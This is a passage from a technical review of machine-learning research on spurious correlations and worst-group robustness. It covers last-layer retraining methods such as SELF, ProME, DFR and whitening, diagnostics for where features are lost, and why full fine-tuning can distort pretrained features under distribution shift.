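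LaBonte and colleagues proposed a related method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), for held-out data without class labels. SELF compares the predictions of the final ERM model with those of an earlier version of that model and picks the examples on which the two disagree most. Only these examples need class labels. SELF then fine-tunes the existing head on them with the classes balanced. It needed as few as 20 labels. The researchers also tried picking examples at random and picking examples that the ERM model misclassified, which requires class labels for the whole held-out set.

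| How SELF picks examples | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the early version | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Misclassified by the ERM model | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
| At random | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |

Picking retraining examples by disagreement nearly matched DFR overall. Picking misclassified examples failed on CivilComments, perhaps because these are often the hardest or noisiest. The new head sometimes could not fit them at all, which suggests that the frozen features did not separate them.

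Random picking did better than expected, which LaBonte and colleagues took as a sign that group balance does not fully explain the gains from retraining. However, its results varied a lot between runs (by 6.4 points on CelebA).

AFR and SELF both still need some group labels, because they use a small group-labeled validation set to choose settings such as γ or the number of examples. In experiments, SELF still worked with 1% of those labels.

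### Inferring the groups

Other methods try to reconstruct the groups and then train the whole network with them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, do this from the representation itself. They average the features of each class into a prototype and compute a margin for every training example:

margin = cos(Φ(x), own class's prototype) − cos(Φ(x), other class's prototype).

Examples with a low margin resemble the wrong class. ProME puts the half with the lowest margins in one environment and the rest in another, then continues training with a penalty on differences between the two. Finally, it fits a DFR head to each of several saved versions of the network and keeps the best pair of network and head.

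On the Waterbirds training set, this split distinguished mismatched from matched images with a balanced accuracy of 74%. Only 5% of the images are mismatched, so a split into equal halves can score at most 76%, even if it puts every mismatched image in the low half. For the same reason, at least 90% of the images in the low half are matched.

Wang and colleagues collected published worst-group accuracies and sorted them by the group labels each method needs. XRM, in the first row, discovers groups without any group labels and passes them to group DRO.

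| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRM with group DRO | none | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| AFR | choosing settings | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| DFR | fitting the head and choosing settings | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ProME | fitting the head and choosing settings | 93.1% | 89.3% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the scores come from different experimental setups. Still, a method that uses no group labels roughly matches DFR on CelebA, but it requires training the whole network again. CivilComments scores are harder to compare, since some papers merge all the identity groups into one and others keep them separate.

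Inferred groups are most reliable when the shortcut is obvious. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used inferred groups for a dataset of colored digits, where the shortcut is color, which is about as easy to detect as a shortcut can be. The inferred groups matched the true groups more than 95% of the time.

### Testing the free lunch

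Hill and colleagues, including LaBonte and Muthukumar, tried to explain why retraining seemed to help on unbalanced data. Their initial hypothesis combined two known effects.

One was neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge to the class average late in training. Most waterbirds are on water, so the waterbird average would mostly reflect those examples, and a head fitted to it would be biased. Held-out examples do not collapse.

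The other was the tendency of logistic regression, when trained by gradient descent without a penalty, to approach the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. Under some conditions, this classifier has the best worst-group accuracy. Retraining on features that had not collapsed might therefore produce a fairer boundary, even from unbalanced data.

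To look for neural collapse, the researchers measured

NC₁ = (1/C) tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺),

where C is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the features within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages, and ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse. Full collapse would bring NC₁ to zero. An exact calculation for their ResNet-50 would take about 150 gigabytes of memory, so they developed an estimate that needs about two megabytes.

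NC₁ did not approach zero on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Its values on training and held-out data stayed within a factor of ten of each other. The results also did not support the margin half of the hypothesis. The retrained heads were still far from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin was also a poor predictor of its test accuracy, with correlations of about 0.3 on Waterbirds and close to zero on CivilComments.

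Hill and colleagues then tested the effect of group balance directly by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set. They kept the classes balanced and the total amount of data fixed. For a fair comparison, they also trained the ERM models on the examples held out for retraining.

Retraining gave a clear improvement only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. With equal balance it gave no significant gain, and with worse balance the retrained model did worse. The worst-group accuracy of a retrained model closely followed that of an ERM model trained from the start with the same balance. The average correlation was 0.93 on Waterbirds and nearly 1 on CivilComments, but weaker on MultiNLI (0.80) and CelebA (0.74). Each coefficient comes from a sweep over only five ratios. Swin-Tiny, a transformer,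 gave similar results on the two image benchmarks.

Some of the gain from class-balanced last-layer retraining appears to come from a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes during ERM by showing the network rare-class examples more often. On CelebA and CivilComments, this can make worst-group accuracy collapse as training continues. Fitting a linear head on frozen features avoids that problem. Hill and colleagues found that class-balanced retraining usually only matched the accuracy of the best class-balanced ERM model.

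For Waterbirds, they point out that the retraining data in the 2023 paper came from the better-balanced validation set. This explanation seems incomplete, because LaBonte and colleagues also ran the 95/5 split on the training set alone. Retraining also beat every ERM model by at least one standard deviation in three combinations of balancing methods on CelebA and CivilComments. Group balance explains most of the gain, but perhaps not all of it.

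Equal group sizes don't always give the best worst-group accuracy. On MultiNLI, it fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that the best mix for MultiNLI has more majority examples.

The amount of data also matters, as does whether the network has already trained on it. Wang and colleagues fitted two group-balanced heads on the same ProME features. On Waterbirds, the head fitted on training data scored 73.8% and the one fitted on validation data scored 92.5%. The smallest training group has 56 images, and the network had already trained on all of them. On CelebA, where the smallest training group has 1,387 images, the gap was under two points.

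### What group balance implies about the features

The results of Hill and colleagues suggest that ERM learns useful features even from unbalanced data. A network trained on unbalanced data, with its last layer then retrained on balanced data, did about as well as one trained on balanced data throughout. If unbalanced training had destroyed or missed important features, the retrained model should have done much worse.

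Wang and colleagues found similar evidence when they compared four variants of ProME's training stage on Waterbirds, including one without the penalty. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% with the original heads and from 90.3% to 91.6% with new ones. Replacing the heads removed most of the gap, so the variants differed mainly in their heads. Izmailov and colleagues had reported the same pattern for group DRO in 2022.

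These experiments do not show that ERM learns every feature a model might need, because the networks started from pretrained weights and the test groups were new mixtures of familiar birds, faces and sentences. Hill and colleagues also do not explain why ERM learns core features alongside spurious ones.

### Why a new head prefers high-variance features

A new head also depends on the scale of the features. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show this with the maximum-margin classifier, which solves

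minimize ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

Here xᵢ is the features of example i, centered at zero. The head uses the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 toward its correct class. A feature with a large variance can produce that score with a small weight.

Suppose the bird feature in the toy model is still ±1, but the background feature is now ±5, which gives it a variance of 25. To contribute 1 to the score, the bird feature needs a weight of 1, which adds 1 to ‖w‖². The background feature needs a weight of only 0.2, which adds 0.04, or one twenty-fifth as much. If every training image is matched, the solution with the smallest ‖w‖² is w = (1/26, 5/26), and 96% of the score comes from the background.

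The same holds for a full representation. Rotate the features into uncorrelated directions with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and let v_k be the change in the score when direction k increases by one standard deviation. Then

‖w‖² = Σ_k v_k²/λ_k.

The penalty on each direction is divided by its variance, so the head relies more on high-variance directions even when others separate the classes equally well. This is a form of simplicity bias that arises in the last layer alone.

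In the two-feature example, one mismatched image of each kind would force the solution w = (1, 0), which ignores the background. But a real representation has thousands of other features, and the head can use irrelevant ones to memorize the mismatched images. Holstege and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 training examples, 90% of them matched, and a spurious feature with five times the scale of the core feature. As they added noise features, the ordinary head relied more on the spurious feature, and its accuracy fell on data without the spurious correlation.

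This argument is still relevant in practice, even though Hill and colleagues found that retrained heads do not get close to the maximum-margin solution. Holstege and colleagues show that an ordinary L2 penalty has the same effect. Logistic regression with a penalty of strength τ minimizes the average loss plus τ Σ_k v_k²/λ_k, so the penalty for a given v_k is smaller in high-variance directions.

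### Whitening

Whitening removes this reduction in the penalty. It rotates the features into uncorrelated directions and divides each one by its standard deviation, so every direction has variance 1. The penalty becomes Σ_k v_k². Whitening requires no labels and no knowledge of what the spurious feature is.

DFR standardizes each feature separately, but correlated features can still combine into a high-variance direction. If 25 standardized features all carry the same information about the background, together they form a direction with a variance of 25. The classifier can then use the background as a shortcut with only small weights, even if no single feature stands out.

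For their simulated data, Holstege and colleagues derived the weights that the maximum-margin head approaches after whitening, when there are many examples and even more noise features. With 90% matched examples and little variation within groups (a standard deviation of 0.1), their formulas imply that the core feature contributes an average of about 0.97 to the score and the spurious feature about 0.02. The two contributions become equal as the share of matched examples approaches 100%. Whitening removes the preference for the larger feature, but the head still needs counterexamples to favor the core feature.

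On the real benchmarks, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a network, froze it, and fitted class-balanced heads on the training data. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 13.5 points higher with whitened features than with unprocessed ones, and 23.6 points higher than with standardized ones. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. The whitened heads relied on directions with much lower variance, as the theory predicts. Newer networks gave similar results, except that standardizing worked about as well as whitening on CelebA.

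Whitening adds less to methods that already correct the head. It improved DFR and AFR on Waterbirds, but made no significant difference to their worst-group accuracy on CelebA or MultiNLI. The Waterbirds validation set in this experiment had only 13 waterbirds on land, so each balanced set for DFR had at most 52 images. With so few images, the penalty probably has a large influence on which features the head uses.

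Whitening also causes a problem when there are about as many examples as features. Some directions then have a measured variance near zero, and dividing by it amplifies noise that the head can use to memorize examples. A more careful estimate of the variances reduces this problem.

A more basic limitation is that whitening assumes the high-variance features are the spurious ones. Holstege and colleagues suggest that this assumption may fail on MultiNLI, where negation words may not be a simple feature and may be needed to judge some sentence pairs. If the core feature has the higher variance, whitening removes a helpful preference for it.

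## When is retraining the last layer not enough?

Retraining the last layer cannot help if its inputs lack the core feature. Balancing the data, penalizing large weights and whitening the features change how the layer uses its inputs, but none of them adds information to those inputs.

Failures in real networks are usually less clear-cut. A network may compute the core feature only weakly, or in a unit that also responds to the shortcut. A middle layer may also separate the classes better than the last one. But the networks that learned almost nothing about cars and trucks from perfectly confounded MNIST-CIFAR images come close to the extreme case.

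### A core feature that is noisier than the shortcut

In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label in every image, while the background disagrees with the label in 5% of training images. In real datasets, a shortcut can match the label more often than the intended feature does. For example, doctors may disagree about a difficult X-ray, so even a perfect reading of the lungs would not always match the recorded label.

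Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, found that the success of last-layer retraining depends on which of the two is noisier. In simplified form, their model is

training data: y = u + ε_core, v = y + ε_spu,
test data: y = u + ε_core, v = ε_spu.

Here y is a numerical label, u is the core signal, and v is the shortcut, which has nothing to do with the label in the test data. The ε terms are independent noise with variances η²_core and η²_spu. The best predictor on the training data is

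αu + (1 − α)v, where α = η²_spu / (η²_core + η²_spu),

so the noisier signal gets less weight.

Suppose a network has a single feature, which training makes equal to this mixture. To recover u in full, a new head would have to multiply the feature by 1/α, which would also amplify the noise in v. If u has a variance of 1, the core noise 0.01 and the spurious noise 0.09, then α is 0.9, and the best new head has a squared error about 11% above the minimum. If the two noise variances are swapped, α is 0.1 and the error is about six times the minimum.

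The researchers proved similar bounds for two-layer linear networks with many features and unlimited data. When the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the error after long training and last-layer retraining is at most 1 + η²_core/η²_spu times the minimum. When the core noise is larger, the excess error can grow in proportion to η²_core/η²_spu.

They then tested the prediction on Dominoes images, with cars and trucks as the core feature and digits as the shortcut. They flipped between 0% and 20% of the labels for each half of the image, which gave 25 combinations of noise levels, and scored the models against the true labels. For each combination, they fitted a new head on an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 before and after ERM training on the noisy data. ERM training improved the retrained accuracy by 6.7 points when the core noise was smaller than the spurious noise. As the core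 noise grew relative to the spurious noise, this gain turned into a loss of up to 12 points.

On Waterbirds, ERM training improved worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining by 1.8 points with clean labels but reduced it by 5.5 points with 10% core noise. It already reduced accuracy at 6% core noise, just above the 5% spurious noise. On CelebA, the improvement shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5.

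### Freezing some features before training

Ye, Zou and Zhang's remedy, Freeze then Train, keeps some features away from the noisy labels:

1. Run the training images through the pretrained network and use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which its features vary most. This step uses no labels.
2. Freeze those directions as a fraction p of the final representation.
3. Train a second copy of the network by ERM to supply the remaining features, with one head on top of both parts.
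4. Fit a new head on data from the test environment.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after training a new head. The researchers used only two groups, one per background, so these scores are not comparable with the four-group scores elsewhere.

| Core noise | ERM features only | Freeze then Train, p = 0.25 | Frozen features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
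| 4% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.6% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |

The noise hardly affected the frozen features, and at 10% noise, using them alone worked best. So on Waterbirds, the method works largely by preserving the features learned in ImageNet pretraining. Ye, Zou and Zhang point out that PCA would not work on a network with random weights. Another unsupervised method could replace it, but that method would also have to find the core feature.

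Noisy labels are also a problem for methods that emphasize the examples a first model misclassified. At 10% core noise, Just Train Twice scored 78.6%, nine points below ERM, probably because many of the examples it emphasized had wrong labels.

### A new head that still responds to the shortcut

A large gain in worst-group accuracy does not prove that the new head ignores the shortcut. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied DFR to classifying photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Patients had colored patches on their skin in 46% of the benign training images and in none of the malignant ones. To create the missing group of malignant lesions with patches, the researchers digitally added patches to 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images.

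| Group | ERM | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but they define the worst group as the one where the ERM model did worst. After retraining, the lowest group accuracy was 77.7%, for benign lesions without a patch. The gain was 13 points instead of 21 by the usual definition, which uses each model's own worst group.

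With the new head, accuracy was 18 points higher for benign lesions with a patch than for those without one, and 13 points higher for malignant lesions with a patch. If the head ignored patches, accuracy within each class should be about the same with and without them. A simple rule that patches mean "benign" would have lowered accuracy on malignant lesions with patches. The new head may have learned to tell real patches from digitally added ones, since the validation and test images both contain that difference. The benign images with patches may also be easier to classify.

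Le and colleagues looked for the cause with class activation maps, which show the parts of an image that contribute to a score. The value of the map at position p is

M(p) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(p),

where Aₖ(p) is the response of unit k at that position and wₖ is its weight in the head. In some images, the patch still contributed to the score after DFR, although less than the lesion did. Some units responded only to lesions and others only to patches or irrelevant areas. At least one unit that DFR kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but switched to the patch when there was one.

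DFR had set 96% of the weights to zero on this dataset, leaving about 80 of the 2,048 units, so a few mixed units could matter. The last layer can sometimes separate mixed features. If one unit computes c + s and another computes s, weights of 1 and −1 recover c. But subtraction cannot recover the lesion from a unit that stops responding to it whenever a patch appears.

This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from a few example images and Le and colleagues warn that activation maps may be inaccurate. They also leave open whether the problem is the features or how logistic regression selects them.

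### Features that an earlier layer makes easier to use

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, compared the last layer with earlier ones. They froze trained networks and fitted a separate linear classifier on the output of each layer, once with data from the shifted target distribution and once with only the original training data. For the benchmarks in this table, the target data were group-balanced, and the scores are worst-group accuracies. MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA with more than one shortcut.

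| Benchmark | Training data: last layer | Training data: best earlier layer | Target data: last layer | Target data: best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% | 88.6% | 89.7% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% | 76.4% | 79.6% |

Earlier layers improved on the last layer much more when the classifier trained without target data. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the last layer did almost as well as the best earlier layer once the classifier had balanced data, so the last layer had not lost much of the core feature. With biased training data, the classifier learned worse weights for the last layer's features than for those of earlier layers. Even when they trained without target data, Uselis and Oh used held-out target data to choose the layer and the settings.

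The amount of target data also matters, because a feature can be present in the last layer and still take many examples to extract. With at most 3% of the target data, the best earlier layer beat the last layer by 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27 on MultiCelebA.

Other datasets give better evidence of lost information. With plenty of target data, earlier layers of a ResNet beat the last one by 16.8 points on Colored MNIST and by 6.3 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. For vision transformers, the gains were only 1.1 and 1.3 points. These gains are upper limits, because the researchers used the test data to choose the best layer.

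Colored MNIST also fits the theory of Ye, Zou and Zhang. Some of the dataset's training labels are wrong, and color predicts the recorded label better than the digit does. They expect ERM to learn the core feature poorly under these conditions.

Earlier layers of a ResNet have more features than the last, which could have explained the gains from using them. Uselis and Oh therefore used PCA to reduce every layer of a ResNet-18 to 512 features. On corrupted CIFAR-10, layer 6 still scored 74.6%, compared with 69.9% for the last layer. They also replaced the linear classifier with a small nonlinear network, in case the last layer held the information in a form that a linear classifier could not use. This raised the last layer's accuracy only slightly, from 70.3% to 71.0%.

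To see why the last layer transfers less well, they measured how far new examples of a group lie from its training examples:

sensitivity = |1 − d(train, test) / d(train, train)|.

The term d is the average squared distance between examples of the same group at a given layer. A sensitivity of 0 means that test examples are as far from the training examples as the training examples are from each other. On CelebA and MultiCelebA, sensitivity for minority groups was highest at the last layer. One explanation is that the network had memorized the few minority training images and mapped them away from new images of the same group.

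No single layer was best in every case. With only training data, the second-to-last layer was best on Waterbirds, but layer 5 of 8 was best on CelebA. Accuracy on in-distribution data was usually highest at or near the last layer, so moving to an earlier layer can lower accuracy when there is no distribution shift.

### Head2Toe: a linear model on all layers

A classifier can use features from more than one layer. Head2Toe (Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2022) selects features from the whole network for a new task.

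1. Run the new task's training images through a frozen network and save the outputs of every layer. Average neighboring positions to reduce their number, and scale each layer's features to the same total size.
2. Join all the features into one long list and fit a linear head with a group-lasso penalty, Σᵢ sᵢ, where sᵢ = √(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ²) and wᵢⱼ is the weight of feature i for class j. The penalty pushes all the weights of an unhelpful feature toward zero together.
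3. Rank the features by sᵢ and keep the top fraction, using cross-validation to choose its size.
4. Fit a new linear head on the selected features alone.

The method often keeps a few thousand features out of more than a million. The reason to expect it to compete with fine-tuning is that fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. The change in the network's output is then approximately

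Σᵢ hᵢcᵢ(x),

where hᵢ is the activation of unit i anywhere in the network. Fine-tuning thus behaves roughly like a new head on all layers, except that the coefficients cᵢ(x) can vary with the input. Head2Toe uses fixed ones.

Evci and colleagues tested the method on 19 image tasks with 1,000 training examples each. The table shows the mean result and the results on four individual tasks for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

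| Task | New last layer | Head2Toe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 19 tasks | 57.0% | 65.8% | 63.6% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 47.5% | 84.1% | 87.8% |
| Pet breeds | 87.4% | 87.6% | 79.1% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 34.4% | 32.9% | 16.6% |
| Location of a shape (dSprites) | 40.4% | 64.9% | 94.8% |

Pets resemble ImageNet photographs, so the last layer already had what the task needed. A network trained to name objects is less likely to keep details of house numbers in its last layer, but the earlier layers still had them. On the location task, frozen features were not enough for a linear head, whichever layer they came from. Full fine-tuning beat Head2Toe by 30 points, and even a network trained from scratch scored 87.9%.

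Across the 19 tasks, earlier layers helped most when the task was far from ImageNet. Evci and colleagues measured a task's closeness to ImageNet by how much a new last layer on the pretrained network outperformed training from scratch. The correlation between this measure and the gain from adding the best single earlier layer was −0.75. These are new tasks with new labels, so the results do not directly predict what happens when a spurious correlation no longer holds.

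### When the training data lack variety

Reading from every layer will not help if training never produced the right features. *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) studied this using small language models and artificial text with controlled variety.

Each training sequence has 50 tokens and combines one of 100 facts with a background from one of ten templates. A fact is a pair of tokens, like a person and a birthplace in real text. In the hardest version, each template has its own probabilities for which generic token follows which, and its own two positions for the fact.

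Diversity is the share of templates in which each fact appears during training. At a diversity of 0.1, each fact appears in one template, and at 0.9 it appears in nine. Every fact and every template appears about equally often in both cases, so only the combinations change. The 0.1 setting resembles Waterbirds with a perfect correlation, because each fact always appears in the same template, just as each type of bird would always appear against the same background.

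The researchers gave the model the first half of a sequence, including the first token of a fact. The model had to produce the fact's second token, put it in the right position, and continue the background with the right probabilities. Models at every diversity level eventually did this perfectly for familiar combinations of fact and template. When a fact appeared in a new template, the models trained at diversity level 0.1 failed to recall it, and neither longer training nor a ten-layer model fixed this. But when all templates placed facts in the same two positions, low diversity only delayed recall slightly.

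Behnia and colleagues then retrained the output layer, which turns the final features into a score for every token.

| Features learned at | Output layer retrained at | Are the features frozen? | Result in new templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | yes | little improvement |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | yes | perfect |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | no | performance drops |

Retraining on diverse data did not repair features learned from uniform data. When the features were already good, the output layer could learn the right rule even from uniform data. However, the last row shows that further training on uniform data damaged these good features.

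To locate the failure, the researchers also swapped modules between models. They took one part of a model trained at 0.9, froze it inside a new model with the same starting weights, facts and templates, and trained the rest at 0.1. For attention, they copied the patterns that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, rather than the weights, and did so at every step.

Transplanting either the token embeddings (the vectors that represent each input token) or the attention patterns almost fully restored the placement of facts and greatly improved the background. But transplanting the embeddings, the attention patterns or the output layer alone did not restore recall of the facts. Recall improved when the researchers transplanted the output layer together with the embeddings or the attention patterns. So one good module was not enough to restore recall while the others could still adapt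 to uniform data.

Greater diversity can also slow learning. After about 3,000 training steps, models with intermediate diversity recalled facts best, and the most diverse setting needed longer to overtake them. Behnia and colleagues traced this delay to the output layer, because it disappeared when they used a well-trained output layer and kept it frozen. These results come from tiny models with 32-dimensional features, so the numbers may not carry over to large language models, which usually see a common fact in many contexts.

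### The case for the last layer

Several of these results are compatible with Kirichenko and colleagues' claim that ERM learns features of both the object and its background. With clean Waterbirds labels, training a new head on ERM features did slightly better than Freeze then Train. With enough balanced data, training the earlier layers as well added only 0.1 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA.

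Giving DFR features from all layers has also produced mixed results. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) used Head2Toe to select features on balanced data, then fitted a DFR head on them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA but fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. On HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images, it rose from 67.3% to 69.7%, which is within the variation between runs. Most of the selected features came from layers near the end of the network.

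A bad result from a new head may also be due to the head rather than the features. In simulations by Holstege and colleagues where an ordinary head relied on the shortcut, whitening the same features gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy as long as there were fewer noise features than training examples.

I find this defense convincing for the standard benchmarks, where pretraining is strong and the core feature is reliable. It does not apply to Colored MNIST or the language models trained on uniform text, where a retrained last layer failed to reach the available accuracy even with suitable data.

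### A layer-by-layer diagnostic

The layer comparison of Uselis and Oh can be turned into a test of where a failure lies:

1. Collect examples that the network has not trained on, with all groups equally common. Divide them into parts for fitting, choosing settings and final testing.
2. Save the output of every layer, reduce each to the same number of features, and whiten them.
3. Fit the same kind of linear classifier on each layer and record its worst-group accuracy.
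4. Repeat this with the pretrained network as it was before training on the task. If possible, also do so with a network trained on data without the shortcut, which shows what accuracy is achievable.

| Result on balanced data | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The old head does badly, but a new head on the last layer does well | The weights | Last-layer retraining |
| The last layer does badly, but an earlier one does well | Later layers lose the feature or make it hard to extract | A head on that layer, or on several layers |
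| Every layer does badly, but the pretrained network does well | Training on the task damaged the feature | Freezing or adding back pretrained features |
| Every layer of both networks does badly | Neither network learned the feature in a usable form | More varied data, or training that seeks missing features |

A few checks can prevent a wrong diagnosis. If the last layer's performance catches up as the fitting set grows, the feature is present, but the layer needs more examples to use it. If a small nonlinear classifier succeeds where the linear one fails, the information is present, but a linear head cannot use it. The skin-lesion results also suggest comparing scores on the same image with and without the shortcut, because high accuracy in every group does not guarantee that the head ignores the shortcut.

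The test still needs labels for the suspected shortcut, and small groups make it unreliable. With 60 test images in a group and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is almost five percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences between layers.

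## Why can fine-tuning make a pretrained model worse under distribution shift?

Ye, Zou and Zhang found that training on noisy labels can damage good pretrained features. Full fine-tuning can damage them even when every label is correct. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning usually performs better than linear probing on in-distribution data but often performs worse out of distribution.

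One explanation is feature distortion. Fine-tuning changes the features along the directions of its training data and leaves them unchanged in other directions. The head adapts to the changed features, so it predicts incorrectly on inputs that depend on the unchanged ones.

### The two-layer linear model

Kumar and colleagues proved their result for a network with two linear layers and squared loss:

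f(x) = vᵀBx.

The matrix B turns an input x with d numbers into k features, and v is the head. The correct labels have the same form, y = v⋆ᵀB⋆x, and pretraining has produced a starting matrix B₀ close to B⋆. For one training example with error e = vᵀBx − y, the gradients of the loss are

∂L/∂B = 2e · v xᵀ,
∂L/∂v = 2e · Bx.

Every change to B is therefore a multiple of a training input. If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input x (xᵀu = 0), training never changes the features Bu.

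The gradient of B also depends on v, and vice versa. With very small training steps, vvᵀ − BBᵀ keeps its starting value, so a head that starts far from a good solution can't reach it without large changes to B.

### A worked example

Suppose the input has two coordinates, the model has one feature, and the correct rule is y = x₁ + x₂, or w = (1, 1). The pretrained feature is B₀ = (0.707, 0.707), which points in the same direction as w. The head starts at v = 0, and the only training example is the input (1, 0) with target 1.

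Linear probing keeps B₀ fixed and solves v × 0.707 = 1, so v = 1.414. The product vB is then (1, 1), which is correct for every input, including inputs in a new direction, such as (0, 1).

Fine-tuning changes v and b₁, the first entry of B. The second entry, b₂, stays at 0.707 because the training input has a zero there. Meanwhile v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of −0.5. Training ends when vb₁ = 1. Substituting b₁ = 1/v gives

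v⁴ + 0.5v² − 1 = 0,

so v ≈ 0.884 and b₁ ≈ 1.132.

| Method | v | B | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | | | 1 | 1 |
| Linear probing | 1.414 | (0.707, 0.707) | 1 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.884 | (1.132, 0.707) | 1 | 0.625 |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 1.414 | (0.707, 0.707) | 1 | 1 |

Fine-tuning fits the training example perfectly, but it does so partly by enlarging b₁. The head v ends up the right size for the enlarged b₁ but too small for b₂. Stopping earlier would not help, because v rises steadily from 0 to 0.884, so the output for (0, 1) is closest to 1 at the end of training, when it reaches 0.625.

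The last row of the table shows linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT), the remedy Kumar and colleagues recommend. It fits the head first and then trains the whole network. In this example, the probed head already has no training error, so both gradients are zero and the second step changes nothing.

With worse pretrained features, fine-tuning can end closer to the truth than probing. If B₀ is (0.6, 0.8), probing ends at (1, 1.33) and fine-tuning at (1, 0.73). Fine-tuning makes the second weight too small, which cancels part of the error from pretraining. If B₀ is (0.8, 0.6) instead, the two errors add up, so probing ends at (1, 0.75) and fine-tuning at (1, 0.51).

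### The general bound

For the linear model, Kumar and colleagues proved that the out-of-distribution loss at every moment of fine-tuning satisfies

√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ_max / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ],

where w⋆ = B⋆ᵀv⋆ is the correct rule. The other symbols have these meanings:

- Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the test inputs, and σ_min(Σ) is its smallest eigenvalue. It is above zero only if the test inputs vary in every direction. This is the sense in which the shift must be large.
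- θ_max is the largest angle between the directions that B₀ uses and the directions at right angles to the training data. Its cosine is above zero if every combination of pretrained features draws partly on directions missing from the training data.
- φ² = |(v₀ᵀv⋆)² − (v⋆ᵀv⋆)²| measures how far the starting head v₀ is from the ideal one.
- ε is the error in the pretrained features.

In words, fine-tuning has an error that it can't get below if the pretrained features are good, the test data go beyond the training data, and the head starts in a poor position. A random or zero head normally does. For the worked example, the bound comes to 0.24 when Σ is the identity matrix, and the actual value of √L_ood is 0.375. (The theorem needs a spare dimension, so this calculation adds a third input that has no effect on the label.)

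The bound subtracts ε, so it gets weaker as the features get worse. Kumar and colleagues explain that the pretraining error and the fine-tuning error may cancel, as they did with B₀ = (0.6, 0.8).

They also found that as B₀ approaches B⋆, the out-of-distribution loss of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. On in-distribution data, fine-tuning does better whenever the pretrained features have some error, because only fine-tuning can adjust them.

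Kumar and colleagues proved that LP-FT has no out-of-distribution error when the pretrained features are perfect, but probing alone has none in that case either. The evidence that LP-FT beats probing alone comes from experiments.

### Ten distribution shifts

Kumar and colleagues tested the three methods on ten distribution shifts, using image networks with strong pretraining, including CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. They chose settings using only in-distribution data. The table gives average accuracies and the results for the six shifts outside ImageNet.

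| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, in-distribution | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Average, ten shifts | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Entity-30 (new subtypes of objects) | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Living-17 (new subtypes of animals) | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
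| DomainNet (sketches to other styles) | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| FMoW (North America to Africa and Europe) | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |

Probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, a close re-creation of CIFAR-10. The theory assumes a large shift, and neither of these is large.

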